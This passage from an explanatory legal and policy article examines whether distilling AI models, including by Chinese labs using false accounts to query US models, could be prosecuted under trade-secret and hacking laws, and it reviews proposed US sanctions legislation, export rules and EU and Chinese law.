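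Legal Layer disagrees, arguing that the secret is the learned behaviour encoded in the weights and that the answers are only the means of getting at it. It accepts that the Supreme Court has treated reverse engineering as fair since *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), but says this protects people who own a product outright, while an API customer only has permission to use the answers on certain conditions. If the customer knowingly breaks those conditions and evades the provider's controls, Legal Layer would call the work acquisition by "improper means", which the Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids, rather than reverse engineering.

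The closest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days from a public website where anyone could compare life insurance prices for free. The federal appeals court for Florida and its neighbours held that taking so much of the underlying database could still be misappropriation, because no person could have gathered it by hand. It cited a 1970 case about photographers who flew over a half-built DuPont chemical plant. The flight was legal, but the court in that case held that using a plane to see a hidden process was improper. According to Legal Layer, a later trial found the Compulife defendants liable for the scraping, and an appeals court upheld that finding in 2024.

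The Compulife bot took almost 11 million quotes a day, more than three times the number of requests Anthropic counted on Alibaba's busiest day. The other differences between the cases favour the distillers. The bot was copying Compulife's secret database piece by piece, whereas a distiller estimates how a model behaves, which is what people ordinarily mean by reverse engineering. Legal Layer concedes this and calls its own theory untested. Compulife's site was also meant for people looking up a few prices, so the bot got past the natural limit on how much a person could copy, while an API is meant for automated requests and a lab that bills by the million tokens invites them.

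The statute's wording also weakens Legal Layer's theory. Its list of improper means includes breaching a duty to maintain secrecy, but a customer who promises not to build a competitor has not promised to keep the model's answers secret, and may usually publish them. The list also includes misrepresentation, which fits the use of false names much better. But a plaintiff has to show both improper means and a secret, so lying to get information that a company gives to every visitor is not trade secret theft.

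Some lawyers would say the whole theory is really a contract claim. Congress deliberately protected reverse engineering, and they argue that a company should not be able to remove that protection through its terms. Legal Layer answers that evading controls is improper under the statute itself, regardless of the contract. Where the customer's access was honest, it claims only that the breach casts doubt on the reverse-engineering defence, and that a court might decide the case on the contract alone. This position is fairly close to that of Sokhansanj, who also wants the law to punish the evasion.

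The labs' claim is strongest for hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported campaigns to extract it. Because the labs encrypt that text and do not sell it to anyone, it is much easier to call secret than an ordinary answer, though a judge would still have to accept the labs' evidence about who took it. One recent lawsuit claimed that jailbreaking a model amounted to stealing trade secrets, but the parties settled before a court ruled.

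A broad ruling for the labs could also create liability for people who never queried a lab's model. Tishler describes a start-up that builds its product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's maker had distilled it from a lab's model in breach of the lab's terms. Trade-secret liability extends to people who had "reason to know" that someone acquired a secret improperly. According to Legal Layer, reason to know would be very hard to prove when the data has passed through several parties. The US agencies' September advisory may have made it somewhat easier by publicly naming six Chinese companies, several of which publish models that American developers use.

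### False accounts and the hacking law

The CFAA punishes people who enter a computer system without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a valid account who uses a model's answers to train a competing model is in much the same position.

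The position changes once a provider has shut someone out. Sokhansanj thinks that returning through false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies could violate the Act. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. An older ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), fits the distillation campaigns even better. The appeals court that covers California held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its network address. The court added that breaking a website's terms would not be enough by itself.

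The law is less clear when a distiller opens a first account under a false name. If a provider admits anyone with a working payment card, a judge might treat the service as open to the public and its terms as only a notice. The identity checks that Anthropic now uses would look more like a real barrier to access, so they may strengthen its legal position even when a reseller gets past them. Using stolen payment cards or API keys is fraud, whatever the thief does with the answers.

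A provider that sued under the CFAA could expect to recover mainly what it spent investigating and responding, not the value of what its rival's model had learned. Prosecutors could seek prison terms, but Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that they would struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone in China. It therefore recommends leading with sanctions and export controls.

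### Washington's response by December 2026

The White House memorandum of April 2026, NSTM-4, created no new offence. In it, the White House promised to tell AI companies about the tactics of foreign distillers, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices for defence and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The Taiwanese news service SUN MEDIA reports that the White House also called the CFAA and the Defend Trade Secrets Act inadequate against large-scale extraction in the memorandum, which would mean that officials there share some of the lawyers' doubts.

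A broader bill is before Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans introduced on 15 April as H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or violate terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. Officials may infer that purpose from the volume of requests, the use of several accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

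Because any one of the three is enough, a foreign company that bought answers honestly but trained on them against the terms would count as an attacker. As introduced, the bill applied to any foreign company that did this, including one in France or Canada, but not to American companies, so it would not cover xAI's admitted distillation of OpenAI's models. SUN MEDIA reports criticism that private terms of service vary too much and change too often to be the basis for federal sanctions. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction before sanctions, along with a public summary of the evidence against each company. Their proposal is similar to the distinction that Sokhansanj and Lambert draw.

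The State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers, and the resellers who supply them with accounts, for the bill's public list. The president could freeze the American assets of both. A committee would also have to vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, but only for attacks that officials identified after the first assessment. The campaigns that Anthropic has already reported would therefore expose the companies behind them to a freeze but would not force a vote. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker. The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered it again in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*,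 Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. If it has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

Other proposals are narrower or less advanced. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim have planned their own sanctions bill. In October, members of both parties proposed that NIST develop guidance on countering distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

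The government doesn't need a new law to punish the accused labs. Officials can put a company on the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe", on specific facts, that it threatens American security or foreign policy. Just Security thinks the reported campaigns meet that test, and would freeze assets only if listing the labs didn't change their behaviour. Yet the government had listed nobody for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Days later, it imposed sanctions on Linwei Ding's company over stolen documents, a case in which a jury had already found theft.

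Experience suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would not stop the copying on its own. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says Zhipu was still distilling Claude this summer. Just Security says that Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, and that Chinese labs have rented computing power abroad.

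The government has since restricted that last route. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November covers overseas data centres that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule applies whether or not a company has distilled anything. Some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation would slow Chinese labs sooner, by making post-training harder, but that limits on computing would do more to delay the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

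### How far the labs may cooperate

Competitors who exchange information about their customers risk breaking antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that share signs of a cyber threat for defensive purposes, and protects them from some lawsuits. But it doesn't count conduct that "solely involves" breaking consumer terms of service or a consumer licence as a threat. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore have a good case for exchanging details of stolen credentials or of accounts that evade bans, but a weaker one for exchanging the name of a paying customer whom they only suspect of training a model on their models' answers.

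Congress has been keeping the cyber information-sharing law in force through short extensions. It was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, until a stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the defence bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The Senate voted in July not to begin debate on its own version of the bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). In early December negotiators were discussing another stopgap into late March (The Ritz Herald, *Congress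 Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*), which could extend the law again.

### Europe and China

How a rival got the outputs would matter under European law too. Legal Layer says the EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits reverse engineering unless a contract forbids it. A separate copyright rule lets companies mine text for AI training if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. That rule matters only if someone owns the text, which is doubtful for a model's answers. Legal Layer also mentions the EU's special right in databases, but that right is a poor fit because the EU's highest court held in 2004 that it protects investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data.

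China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, seems to cover some of the alleged conduct. It forbids a business to use fraud or evade technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Anthropic could have trouble showing such harm in a Chinese court, since it does not sell Claude in China. But the law still weakens the commerce ministry's complaint that the American accusations have no legal backing, at least for accusations about false accounts.

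Chinese officials went a little further in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials warned them in Chengdu that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases, a US official told Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments. The offer obliges them to do little as long as no court has decided when distillation is theft.

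Reuters expected the dispute to add to the friction at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet. Washington announced further limits on China's access to chips two days before the summit began, and the rule on overseas data centres took effect the day the summit ended. On 1 December the Commerce Department issued guidance on how to comply.
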